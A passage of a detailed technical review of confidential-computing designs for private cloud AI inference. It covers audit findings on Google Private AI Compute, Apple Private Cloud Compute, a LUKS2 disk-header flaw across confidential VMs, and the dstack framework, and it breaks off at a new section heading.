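Google designs the TPUs that process the data, so it could build a leak into them however well it protected everything else. Anderson and colleagues argue that putting Borg Prime in charge of the other servers is appropriate because Google could expose the data anyway, and that it uses Google's existing security procedures. The reviewers knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out.

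Within this limit, the reviewers rate the protection against dishonest employees highly. Data can escape only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allows it, and Google manages each under separate procedures that stop any one insider from compromising it. In its technical brief, Google also claims protection against coordinated insiders, but the reviewers' statement about these procedures covers only an insider acting alone.

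Their argument is sound for a company that makes its own AI chips, but some ways of abusing that power are easier than others. To leak data through a TPU, Google would have to design the leak into a chip, manufacture it and install it, whereas issuing a fraudulent token would only require changing a system that is already running. The reviewers give the token as their practical example, in which Borg Prime could authorise an altered frontend that sends a copy of each request outside. Only the relay would then protect users, and it would hide who they were but not what they had asked.

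One company does not have to control every link in the chain of trust. Meta buys its processors from AMD and NVIDIA, and when Apple extended its own service to Google Cloud in 2026, it based software attestation on at least two independent vendors. Google could have bought its AI chips from another company, but it would have given up hardware that it had designed for its own models and data centres.

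### How timing could unmask a user

The relay and a system of anonymous tokens should prevent anyone at Google from linking a request to a person. The phone goes through the following steps:

1. It asks Google's issuance server for permission to use the service. The server replies with a signed random number and the time.
2. The phone uses a key that its manufacturer built in to sign a new set of certificates containing that number.
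3. It creates a token, disguises it and sends it with the certificates. The server checks the certificates, confirms that the phone hasn't made too many requests and signs the disguised token.
4. The phone removes the disguise and shows the signed token to Cloudflare or Fastly, which opens a tunnel to Google's service.

The phone then repeats the token exchange, using a random number from the server that will handle its request.

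The disguise uses Blind RSA. In a simplified version, the server signs a number *m* by raising it to a secret power *d*. Anyone can check the result by raising it to a public power *e*, which gives *m* again. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large public number. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends *m*·*r*^*e*. The server returns (*m*·*r*^*e*)^*d*, which equals *m*^*d*·*r*. The phone divides this by *r* to get a valid signature on *m*, which the server never received. Because anyone can check an RSA signature, Google can let the relay companies check the tokens. At WhatsApp, only the token service can check a token, because the check requires its secret.

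None of this hides timing, so an insider could compare the issuance server's records with the arrival times of anonymous requests, as at WhatsApp. If only one person was using the service at the time, the match would identify them. Each step of Google's connection also sets an earliest and a latest time for the matching request, which narrows the list of candidates.

The phone must repeat the exchange for each new prompt. This prevents Google from recognising two prompts as coming from the same person, but it also creates another set of times to compare. WhatsApp's app weakens the link by collecting tokens in advance. Google's phones can't do this for the second exchange, because that exchange needs a number from a connection that is already open.

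People with unusual habits are easier to identify. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who regularly uploads large documents. A large request would then keep arriving shortly after the same phone contacts the issuance server. Another person might always send two requests together. An insider could also compare the gap between two token requests with the time the model took to process a large query.

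The reviewers call these links weak and difficult to exploit, and they don't think an attacker could use the habits to identify arbitrary users. They still consider timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider could in principle attempt the attack and would probably go unnoticed. They recommended more anonymisation. Google acknowledged a theoretical risk but replied that the traffic of many users adds enough noise to make matching difficult. The reviewers understood that Google was developing a mitigation.

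Google is more confident in its brief, which describes picking out one user's data from the total traffic as computationally infeasible. That is a fair description of breaking the encryption or the tokens, but matching times only requires access to the right records when traffic is low.

Google and a relay company could also identify users by pooling their records. The reviewers rated this risk informational because pooling would break the relay company's contract and damage both firms' reputations. They thought a court order was the most realistic way for it to happen, and that Google's plan to let outsiders verify its server software would probably make even that detectable.

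### Gaps in the session protocol

The reviewers' main criticism of the Oak Session protocol was that it kept no complete transcript, a running record of all the messages in a connection, usually stored as a hash. If both ends compare transcripts before exchanging private data, they can detect whether someone in the middle has changed, removed or swapped a message. Messages left out of the transcript lack this protection. The reviewers warned that the gap might permit various attacks on the protocol, but they left open whether anyone could exploit it and rated the risk low. Google was working on a fix. In a related recommendation, Trail of Bits advised Meta to tie attestation to the transcript of the whole handshake.

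Two other flaws allowed an attacker to exhaust a program's memory, which threatens the service's availability but not its users' privacy. Oak Session put no limit on the queue of messages waiting for processing. It also accepted unlimited attestation messages before the encrypted handshake began, when it knew nothing about the sender. Limits on both would fix the flaws, and Google said it was addressing them. The report's table of findings rates both as medium risk, although its summary describes the overall risk as low.

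The reviewers also commented on a function that ties an attestation result to the current connection. It checks each successful result, but if there are none, it still reports success. Other parts of the code should prevent this, so the reviewers didn't record a finding, but they advised Google to make the function fail when it has verified nothing. WhatsApp's app similarly accepted a server that supplied no transparency proof.

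### Checks on the phone and traces of a crash

Private AI Compute's frontend also checks the state of each phone that connects and whether the app is genuine, which WhatsApp's servers could not confirm. It does this by following a chain of certificates from the phone back to its manufacturer. The reviewers found this verification fragile and possibly insecure, and rated the risk low. Their public report gives no further detail and no specific reply from Google. They read all of the frontend's code and found no other problems.

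Three related weaknesses could let people overuse the service or lock others out. A malicious app could make a phone generate so many certificates that Google mistakes its owner for an abuser. If a manufacturer's signing certificate leaked, Google might have to revoke it, which would block honest customers with the same make of phone. Someone who extracted the key from their own phone could send unlimited requests. None of them exposes anyone's data, and Google was investigating the malicious app problem.

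Crashes are more dangerous for privacy. When a program fails, computers often save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, and here that copy could include a user's messages. Google had turned this function off, but its crash investigation tool still showed the program's error output, the text in which programs report what went wrong. Developers would have been able to see any private data written there. The reviewers saw no sensitive data in it, rated the finding informational and asked Google to demonstrate that none could appear.

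Google replied that it already had the protection the auditors wanted. Its software marks all processing of user data, and the mark follows the data from one program to the next. Where the mark is present, the logging system keeps only text that programmers wrote into the code. Google said this filter could fail if an engineer deliberately bypassed it, someone changed the settings, or it had a bug. Google relies on code review and release controls to catch the first two and on automated tests to catch the third.

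The reviewers also noticed that the model-serving program had two settings that enabled remote crash dumps. Google said these collect information about a crash without revealing the contents of memory.

### What the auditors had to take on trust

The review covered the overall architecture, but not the confidential computing platform based on AMD SEV-SNP or the phone apps that use the service. The reviewers checked that Google used ALTS correctly but did not review ALTS itself. The whole chain depends on Borg Prime and Keystore, which the reviewers included in their description of the system but not in their list of components for detailed review.

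The reviewers lacked permission to use Google's internal tools, so Google ran the crash tests over a shared screen. It deliberately crashed three programs, the frontend, the pipeline and the model server, and showed that no copy of their memory appeared. This is reasonable evidence that crash dumps were off in those programs at that moment. Google said that only these three programs process raw user data, which the reviewers could not feasibly confirm. The tests did not cover the safety modules, which read the model's answers.

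The reviewers also examined the rules about which other services the programs may contact. Google's list, taken from its production systems on 20 June 2025, contained more than 370 dependencies. Because there were so many, the reviewers checked each one only lightly, looking at what kind of data the service seemed to handle. Some links to the technical descriptions did not work, and others led to several candidates, from which the reviewers picked the most likely. They found few services that obviously affected privacy. The rules limit accidental leaks, but Google's team acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore them.

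Google uses one set of permissions for administrator commands while it installs or repairs a machine and a stricter set while the service is running. Both sets looked appropriate as written. Google said that a machine can't return to the looser set without a fresh installation, but the reviewers did not test that.

Google publishes a program's hash in a public ledger before the program starts serving users. But auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to connect that hash to source code, so in practice only Google and the auditors it admitted could verify the software.

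The verification procedure had gaps. Google's instructions explained how to check the signature that endorses a program but not how to confirm that the signing key was the right one, so a signature made with a malicious key would have passed. The demonstration did not check whether an endorsement appeared in Rekor, a public log for software signatures. The reviewers were also unsure whether the records covered all the configuration files that could affect security. The checking tool had repeated whatever text it received, so it could display a false confirmation, but Google said it had fixed this problem.

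### Two sets of keys with one hash

A small flaw in the same procedure shows how a hash can fail to identify what it stands for. Google groups its signing keys into keysets and refers to each by a hash. To calculate it, Google's example joins three values with spaces, in the order of Keystore address, configuration number and key name, and hashes the result. Anderson and colleagues chose these values to show the problem:

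| | Keystore address | Configuration | Key name | Text that goes into the hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First keyset | david | alice bob | charlie | david alice bob charlie |
| Second keyset | david | alice | bob charlie | david alice bob charlie |

The keysets are different, but their text is the same, so they have the same hash. The hash function works correctly, but its input no longer shows where one value ends and the next begins.

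Google had not specified whether the values may contain spaces. Only if they may is the hash ambiguous, so that an auditor who looked it up could not tell which keyset it represented. The reviewers thought the impact was minimal. They recommended defining the permitted characters and providing a tool that calculates the hash unambiguously. WhatsApp's hash of its model files had a related weakness because it left out the file names.

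### What became of Google's promises in 2026

In November 2025, Google promised that experts would be able to inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it listed only programs that Google had endorsed and third parties could examine. It also promised to continue outside audits, with better access to code and compiled programs, and to extend its bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, to explicitly cover Private AI Compute. The NCC Group report lists all 11 findings as "reported", so it does not confirm that any repair worked.

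On 23 September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan to let the service remember context between sessions and across a person's devices. Until then, the service had erased everything when a task ended. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) explains that the memory will sit in encrypted storage, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model needs the information, a device will connect to an enclave that decrypts it temporarily, processes the request, saves anything new and encrypts it again.

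The 2025 reviewers considered it a protection that servers never stored user data on a physical medium, so an intruder would find only the requests passing through at the time. With memory, an intruder inside the enclave might also see months of a user's accumulated data once the user's device had unlocked it. The stored copy would still be unreadable without the device's key.

Google has kept its promise of further audits. With the announcement, it published the results of an independent audit, an updated technical brief and a public record of its server software. A second firm, Trail of Bits, has been involved. Its *Google Longfellow* (2025), a page about an unrelated cryptography review, links to a September 2026 audit called "Google Private AI Compute, Secure Server-Side Memory", which is probably the one Google published.

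According to Help Net Security, devices will be able to verify that the server software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. The effect depends on what they check. A phone that verified the chip's own report would no longer have to rely on Borg Prime for the frontend's identity. If the phone only compared a program with Google's public record, outsiders could notice a change, but the phone would still need Google's assurance that this program was the one running. In both cases, Google would still make the TPUs.

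Google invited the privacy community to examine the architecture, security proofs and verification protocols, but Help Net Security's account of the announcement does not mention a bug bounty.

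## Apple Private Cloud Compute: inspection open to outside researchers

Apple relies more on inspection by people it hasn't hired, whereas Meta and Google each hired a security firm, showed it private source code and let it publish a report. Since 24 October 2024, anyone has been able to download the software that runs Private Cloud Compute, run a copy on a Mac and claim a reward for breaking its privacy guarantees. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes this public offer, which came after Apple gave some auditors and researchers early access.

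### Apple's five requirements

Apple announced the service in June 2024 in *Private Cloud Compute*. It argued that outsiders usually can't check a cloud provider's promise not to log data, and that a new software release could start logging by mistake without anyone noticing. Its own service therefore had to meet five requirements:

1. Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in logs.
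2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, and researchers can analyse every part that matters. Privacy can't depend on a load balancer, for example, because an engineer might record its traffic while fixing a fault.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user, even by tampering with servers before they reach the data centre.
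5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can check these promises and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

Meta's promises for WhatsApp the following year used much the same terms.

### A whole server as the protected area

WhatsApp's CVMs run on a host they cannot trust. In Apple's original design, the protected area is an entire server, or "node," built around Apple's own chips. The load balancers and gateways are outside it and never hold the keys needed to decrypt a request.

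The hardware root of trust is the same as in an iPhone. Secure Boot lets the server start only software that Apple has approved. The server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that particular server, and nothing can change the list while the server is running. The keys that decrypt requests can't leave the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, whereas WhatsApp's CVMs kept theirs in a file. The Secure Enclave also creates new disk encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the data volume unreadable.

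Apple left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and run commands. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only logs and metrics in a predefined format can leave the node.

Before sealing a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, then activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and phones refuse any server without one. This prevents the flaw that let WhatsApp's app accept any AMD chip.

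But Apple makes the chip, signs the software, certifies the server and writes the code on the phone that checks all of this. Apple could in principle certify a key that doesn't belong to a genuine server, so users have to trust the company much as they have to trust Google.

### How a device decides which servers can read a request

Yannik Dittmar, Marvin Jerome Stephan and colleagues took apart Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone to see whether it follows the published protocol. Their account in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) and Apple's own description give the following sequence:

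1. The device proves to an Apple identity service that it may use the system and receives a long-lived token. A blind signature, as in Google's design, prevents Apple from recognising the token later.
2. Through another company's relay, the device exchanges the long-lived token for a batch of one-time tokens.
3. The device asks a load balancer for servers and receives a short list of those most likely to be free.
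4. It rules out any server whose certificate it can't validate or whose attested measurements don't match a release in the public log.
5. It encrypts the request and locks the decryption key separately to the public key of each remaining server.
6. A gateway checks a one-time token. One of the chosen servers then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, replies and deletes the data.

The short list limits what an attacker gains from one compromised server. If there were 10,000 servers and each list contained 50 chosen at random (both numbers are invented), the compromised server would appear on one list in 200, and the attacker couldn't choose whose list. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put that server on every list. But Apple says that outsiders can audit the selection statistically, and a server that appeared 200 times as often as expected would stand out.

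### What the log holds

The transparency log contains the measurements of all code that runs on the servers. Apple says nobody can remove a release from the log undetected, because its structure is similar to that of the log that protects iMessage keys. WhatsApp's log lacked this cryptographic protection when Hess and colleagues examined it.

Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Meta's auditors had asked for a fixed limit of this kind. But phones trust a release as soon as it is in the log, so a malicious version could handle requests for up to 90 days before researchers had a copy to examine.

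### What researchers get and what stays hidden

The main tool is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. The start-up process and kernel differ slightly from those on the real servers, but the programs that run on top of them are the same. Researchers can check the log's consistency, download any release, start and alter it, and send requests to demonstration models.

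Apple has also published the source code of some important parts under a limited-use licence, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces those checks, and the filter for outgoing logs. Apple left the Secure Enclave's firmware and the bootloader unencrypted in the images, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

For the rest, researchers have only compiled programs, without the internal names that would make them easier to read. Dittmar and colleagues add that the builds, like WhatsApp's, aren't reproducible.

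Outsiders also had no official way to send their own requests to the live service. To send them, the team turned off two of the Mac's built-in protections and collected tokens from several devices in their lab. Apple limited each long-lived token to about 1,000 requests a day. In one case, it blocked a token for one to two months after 400 consecutive requests in a day.

Researchers can't inspect the data centres either. Apple instead commissions SOC 3 reports, for which an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Apple has published one each quarter, starting with the report for the year to July 2025. The reports cover how the servers are prepared, continually verified and protected, but the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services. They are therefore mainly useful for checking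 the data centres, which bounty hunters can't reach, and reveal little about flaws in the code.

The bounty pays for flaws that break the service's promises. These were the maximum rewards in October 2024:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that reaches a user's request data, or sensitive information about the requests, outside the protected area | $250,000 |
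| The same kind of access from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

Apple considers other serious flaws too, and bases the reward on the quality of the report, the proof and the impact on users.

### A file that attestation didn't see

The best-documented result of the bounty is a flaw that Drinor Selmanaj of the security company Sentry found using the Virtual Research Environment. Apple paid $150,000 for it, the maximum reward for an attack from a privileged network position.

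The flaw was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a server starts. It has full administrator rights and downloads and unpacks the sealed packages that contain the rest of the system. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Sentry explains that for some types of archive, the program used the file names inside without checking them. A specially crafted archive could therefore place files outside the intended folder, and those files were still there when the server finished starting.

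Two other checks could have stopped this. In Apple's published source code, the function for validating the packages' configuration was empty. The program could also compare each package with an expected hash, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

Selmanaj used the flaw to send the server's operating data to a computer he controlled. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), the data included request lengths, timings and identifiers, but the published work didn't show any prompts. The outlet also reports that altered and clean research servers looked the same in every attestation field he could inspect. If so, a phone couldn't have told them apart. The configuration was an unmeasured input, like WhatsApp's settings file.

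Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 by validating the file paths. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), dates from 18 May 2026, about ten weeks before Sentry's account. In it, the US cybersecurity agency CISA scores the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10, counting a serious loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity. That seems low for a flaw that let an attacker write files as administrator. However, Selmanaj demonstrated the attack only in the research environment, and there is no report of anyone using it against a production server.

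### Live servers that skipped a check

Dittmar and colleagues tested the real service by altering the tokens stored on their devices. According to Apple's documentation, a server verifies that each one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it. When the researchers swapped tokens between two Macs, the requests still worked. The researchers could also use some one-time tokens between two and five times.

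In the most informative test, the live servers accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures the team had replaced with zeros, although the published source code checks this signature. The servers did reject tokens with a wrong public key identifier, so they performed some checks on the tokens.

None of this exposed anyone's messages. An attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token, and the skipped checks mainly weaken Apple's ability to block abuse later. The one privacy concern is an extra value that comes with each one-time token and can link it to the long-lived token. This value exists to support the check that the live service wasn't making. The published code implies that the device sends it to the server, which would let a compromised server work out which requests came from the same device.

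The team reported these problems to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

These results are awkward for a system built on verifiable software, because researchers could read a check in the code even though it wasn't active in production. The most likely explanation is that a setting kept the check inactive. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the contents of Apple's security guide on 7 July 2026. The guide has a section on properties that Apple can change while a server is running and a list of the programs that read them. Attestation can prove which program is running without showing how it behaves under a particular configuration.

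### How much the public record proves

In *PCC* (2024), published on 14 June, Trail of Bits called the design exceptional and ahead of most other cloud AI applications. It based this opinion on Apple's description, because the software and tools weren't public until October.

There has been little outside research on Private Cloud Compute, although anyone can inspect it. Dittmar and colleagues knew of no earlier in-depth research on the service by anyone but Apple. Some people had used the research environment for other purposes, such as running a virtual iPhone.

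The small number of known flaws is weak evidence that the system is secure. Unlike an audit, a bounty programme leaves no record of what people examined or for how long. A researcher who spends a month on the log filter and finds nothing usually publishes nothing, so outsiders can't tell that anyone looked. Apple's programme does have the advantage over a fixed review that work can continue after every release. Selmanaj's flaw came to light in the programme's second year.

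The team also confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol and found no sign that an earlier request influenced a later answer. The second finding fits Apple's claim that it keeps no data, although a server could store requests without letting them affect its answers.

### New features and Google's data centres

The service has grown beyond summarising text. ConductAtlas's copy of the guide lists image generation, speech, analysis of home security videos and an agent that uses tools over a long connection and keeps limited state between requests. One kind of server also checks other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device, as WhatsApp's orchestrator does. Each feature gives researchers more to examine, and the state the agent keeps complicates the promise of stateless computation.

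In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning. The models there belong to a new generation that Apple built with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple's own servers remain in use, and the regions and capacity of the expansion are undisclosed.

On Google's machines, the models run in CVMs, so the host is again a potential threat. Like Meta, Apple distrusts the host, but it also measures and publishes the host's firmware and operating system. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google say that the two companies built an open-source host system for this purpose. A malicious hypervisor would then have to get past attestation before it could spy on the CVM through side channels. However, this design increases the amount of code in which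 a flaw could compromise security.

Other parts of the design address weaknesses that auditors found at WhatsApp. A separate CVM with no outside inputs holds the attested keys, and an append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Apple also relies on more than one vendor for attestation, so one dishonest or hacked vendor shouldn't be enough to leak user data. In this respect, the version on Google's machines could be easier to trust than the original, where Apple vouches for everything.

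Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises a scale for AI services that Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented at a conference that month. The scale runs from level 0, where users rely on a company's policies, to level 3, which adds defences against advanced side channels and supply-chain tampering. Because Apple wrote the scale, it is more useful for deciding what to ask about a service than for grading one.

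The Google Cloud version wasn't complete at launch. Apple said it would add protections gradually during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year. The original research environment simulates a server with an Apple chip, so researchers need different tools for Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Apple promised those tools, along with access to live servers in a research mode through the bounty programme. Live access could let outsiders look for the kind of mismatch that Dittmar's team found by editing tokens on their own Macs, if the research mode uses the same settings as production.

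## Disk encryption and smaller providers: one flaw across several platforms

In October 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed the same flaw in eight confidential computing systems. Its report, *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), explains that anyone able to write to these systems' disks could read all the confidential data stored there and change it at will. The firm had no sign that anyone had used the flaw.

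WhatsApp's service would expose little data this way because it keeps no messages after a session. But a service that remembers past conversations, as Google plans for Private AI Compute, needs storage that outlasts the CVM, and the host supplies that storage.

### How the disk header decides the encryption

LUKS2 (Linux Unified Key Setup, version 2) is a format for encrypted disks on Linux. It originally protected the hard disks of switched-off PCs and servers, where the attacker is typically a thief who reads the disk. A CVM's host can also edit the disk and return it to the CVM.

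A LUKS2 disk starts with a header, followed by the encrypted data. A single volume key encrypts the data. The header contains "keyslots", which hold copies of this key, each copy locked with a password or token. It also specifies the encryption method, or cipher, for each keyslot and for the data. The software uses a hash of the volume key to check that the password was right.

Cryptsetup, the standard Linux tool for these disks, follows whatever the header specifies. It accepts the null cipher, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. If the header names this cipher, the CVM opens the disk without an error and writes its secrets there unencrypted. The CVM also reads back anything the host has put there, including configuration files. The launch measurement doesn't cover the header, so it stays the same.

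The null cipher can appear in two places, and they differ in what the attacker needs:

| Where the null cipher appears | What the attacker needs | Response of cryptsetup 2.8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyslot | Nothing, because any password opens the slot | Refuses the disk, unless the password is empty |
| Stored data | The header of a disk formatted with the CVM's own password | Still accepts the disk |

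A hostile host can easily meet the requirement in the second row because it already stores the CVM's disk. Cryptsetup 2.8.1, released on 19 October 2025, is therefore only a partial fix. Cryptsetup's maintainers told Trail of Bits that LUKS isn't meant to provide integrity in this setting and that older systems need the null cipher. The people who build CVMs therefore have to deal with the problem themselves. According to Trail of Bits, very few Linux tools are designed to protect a virtual machine from its host.

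### The repairs and the systems affected

Trail of Bits came across the flaw on 8 October during a security review. It had notified all the projects by 18 October and published its account on 30 October. It recommends that the CVM first copy the header into its own protected memory and open the disk with that copy. Otherwise, the host could present a good header for the check and swap it before the CVM opens the disk. The CVM can then verify the copy in one of three ways:

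- It can compute a message authentication code, a short value that depends on the whole header and a secret key. Without the key, the host can't produce a matching code for a changed header. Trail of Bits prefers this method.
- It can check the settings in the header against a list of safe values. This works with existing disks, but it catches only the settings that the developers thought to check.
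- It can add the header to its attestation evidence, after removing the random values that differ from disk to disk. A remote key service can then refuse to release a key to a CVM with an unsafe header.

Flashbots (for its tdx-init software) and Fortanix (for Salmiac) chose the authentication code. Edgeless Systems' Constellation, Oasis ROFL, dstack, Cosmian VM and Secret Network chose to check the settings. The eighth project, Confidential Containers, said its storage feature was still in development and that it would use the advice as the feature matured.

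An authentication code proves that a header is genuine but not that it is the latest one, so a host could still put back an old copy of the whole disk. A genuine header also doesn't protect the data against tampering. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a CVM's storage despite LUKS encryption. It also notes that the encryption settings affect how hard the encryption is to break by brute force.

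Edgeless Systems had to repair a second product, Contrast, which isn't on Trail of Bits' list. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h* (2025) states that a malicious host could supply a prepared disk and read what the CVM wrote to it. According to the developers' explanation, reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h*, Contrast treated any disk that already had a LUKS header as one the CVM had encrypted before a restart. If the disk then opened, Contrast treated it as protected.

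Contrast 1.12.1 included the partly repaired cryptsetup. The developers thought that a host might still alter the header in other ways, such as by selecting a weak cipher, so version 1.13.0 moved the header into protected memory and checked it there. That version also added integrity protection for the stored data.

These are the public identifiers for dstack and the two Edgeless products:

| System | Identifier | Severity score out of 10 | First repaired version |
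|---|---|---|---|
| dstack | CVE-2025-59054 | 8.5 | 0.5.4 |
| Constellation | CVE-2025-58356 | 8.3 | 2.24.0 |
| Contrast | GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h | 5.7 | 1.12.1 |

The scores for dstack and Constellation come from *CVE-2025-59054* and *CVE-2025-58356*, published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Both scores use version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while Contrast's uses version 3.1, so they aren't directly comparable with it. Contrast's score also excludes harm from altered data, because its volumes already lacked integrity protection.

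Trail of Bits lists private AI inference, private blockchains and joint data analysis as typical uses of such CVMs, but it doesn't say which of the eight systems run AI models. The clearest link to AI is Contrast, which Edgeless Systems' Privatemode AI service uses to attest the machines that run its models, according to Meta's *Case Study* of the company. Among CVMs using Contrast, the flaw affected only those with its persistent storage, so Privatemode may not have been exposed. Dstack also handles attestation of NVIDIA GPUs.

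### How dstack releases a disk key

A CVM with an encrypted disk needs to get its key from outside each time it starts, because it can't keep the key on the disk that the key unlocks and its memory is lost when it shuts down. One solution is a separate key service that releases the key to any CVM that proves it is running approved software.

Dstack, an open-source framework from Phala Network, works this way. It runs containers (packaged applications) inside CVMs on Intel's TDX technology. The security firm zkSecurity reviewed it with two consultants between 26 May and 13 June 2025, and zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes how an application gets its keys:

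1. The host starts the CVM, and Intel's hardware measures the initial firmware. TDX also has four runtime registers, to which software can add measurements but which it can't reset. The first three record the rest of the start-up software.
2. Dstack's software hashes the application's configuration file, which lists the containers to run, and adds the hash to the fourth register.
3. The CVM requests its keys from the key service.
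4. The service returns several keys, including one for the disk, one for decrypting the application's settings and one for signing.
5. On its first start, the CVM formats the disk with LUKS2. On later starts, it opens the existing disk with the same key.

Each application has an identifier, which by default is a hash of its first configuration file. The identifier stays the same when the developer updates the application, so the new version can get the old keys and read the old data. The configuration hash in the fourth register does change, and the key service is supposed to use it to decide whether the new version may have the keys. Whoever sets that rule controls upgrades, and anyone who can get a malicious version approved can read everything earlier versions stored.

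Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, propose leaving this decision to smart contracts, which are programs that run publicly on a blockchain, so that no central authority controls the code. Developers must then follow the contract's rules to change the application. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on Flashbots' forum, treats the application's developers and administrators as possible attackers but assumes that dstack's operating system, key service, gateway and contracts work correctly.

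Someone who took over the key service could obtain the disk key of every application that relied on it. ZkSecurity acknowledges that it overlooked some of the key service's workings that were within the audit's scope, and it recommended a separate audit of the service. The report doesn't cover key rotation, the regular replacement of old keys with new ones.

### Ways around the upgrade rules

ZkSecurity recorded 14 findings: one of high severity, seven medium, four low and two informational. Phala's own summary, *dstack Security Audit*, reports only 12.

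The finding most relevant to upgrades concerned the test set-up in dstack's introductory instructions. Its key service had no upgrade policy, so it released the original keys regardless of the configuration hash. A hostile host could have changed a script that runs before the application starts, received the genuine keys and leaked them. The attestation report recorded the change, but nothing checked it against an approved version.

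The auditors rated this medium severity. They recommended requiring a policy in the default set-up, or at least clearly instructing users to create one. Phala expanded its documentation, so anyone who builds a live service from the example still has to read the warning.

Software could also change without changing the configuration hash. The configuration file could refer to a container by a label such as "latest", and whoever controls the online store of containers can attach that label to different software without changing the file, its hash or the attestation. ZkSecurity recommended rejecting any container that the file doesn't identify by the hash of its contents. Phala agreed to require this for production use in its documentation and official examples.

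Dstack's handling of settings had a similar weakness. Dstack encrypts an application's secret settings with a public key before they pass through the host. The host can't read them but could replace them, because anyone can encrypt a new set with the same key. The auditors called for a signature showing who wrote the settings. Dstack already accepted only the variable names that the developer had listed, a protection that WhatsApp's service lacked before its audit. Phala published a security guide and planned a secret token that would let an application recognise genuine settings.

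Two more configuration files from the host were missing from the attestation evidence. ZkSecurity wanted dstack to measure them, but Phala instead documented why it considered this unnecessary.

The one high-severity finding was that dstack started the CVM with a firmware version that trusts the hypervisor. The firmware's developers also offer a version that treats the hypervisor as an attacker, and Phala switched to it.

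It also removed a program that lets a host run commands and read files inside a virtual machine. To start the program, the host would have had to attach a particular device. Adding the device at launch would have changed the measurements, and the virtual machine's layout at the time happened to prevent adding it later. The auditors considered this barrier too fragile to rely on.

The audit's scope included the disk-encryption tool, and the report describes how dstack formats its disks, but the findings don't include the header flaw. The command that creates a disk names a strong cipher, so the code looks safe, but the header decides which cipher applies when the CVM reopens the disk. Trail of Bits reported the flaw to dstack four months after the audit ended.

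### The library that checks Intel's signatures

Dstack uses the dcap-qvl library to verify attestation evidence from Intel chips. A thorough review of this library was outside zkSecurity's scope, but the auditors found that it didn't check whether Intel had revoked a chip's certificate. Intel's revocation list already contained certificates, some of them revoked because of compromised keys. Phala added the check, and zkSecurity recommended a dedicated audit of the library.

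In January 2026, Rahul Saxena of Bluethroat Labs found a more serious gap there. On Intel's chips, an enclave called the quoting enclave signs the attestation evidence, so a verifier has to confirm that this enclave is genuine. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) states that the library didn't require this check and could have accepted evidence signed by an unauthorised enclave.

Phala rated the finding critical. OSV's *CVE-2026-22696*, an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, states that the gap affected every deployment that used the library for this purpose. Version 0.3.9 verifies the signature on Intel's description of the genuine enclave and checks the enclave against that description.

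Saxena also found that the verifier reported outdated or revoked chip firmware but didn't reject it, so an application that checked only the overall "valid" result could have trusted a vulnerable machine. The verifier now enforces the check by default, and Phala has deprecated the valid-or-invalid result so that developers have to look at the machine's security status. Phala describes this as a move from policies set by each user to mandatory platform checks.

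A related problem was that Phala's Trust Center, which displays attestation results, showed GPU evidence without verifying NVIDIA's certificates. It now verifies them and uses a fresh random number, but the check that the GPU is in its protected mode at start-up was still only planned in February 2026.

Phala declined to act on one point, the lack of freshness in dstack's RA-TLS certificates. It argued that an attacker would first have to extract a key from a running CVM, and that the right response to such a theft is to revoke the measurement. But someone would first have to notice the theft, and because every honest CVM running that version has the same measurement, the operator would have to retire the version everywhere. Trail of Bits rated the same omission high severity at WhatsApp, and Meta fixed it.

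### ExpressAI: keys that come from a password

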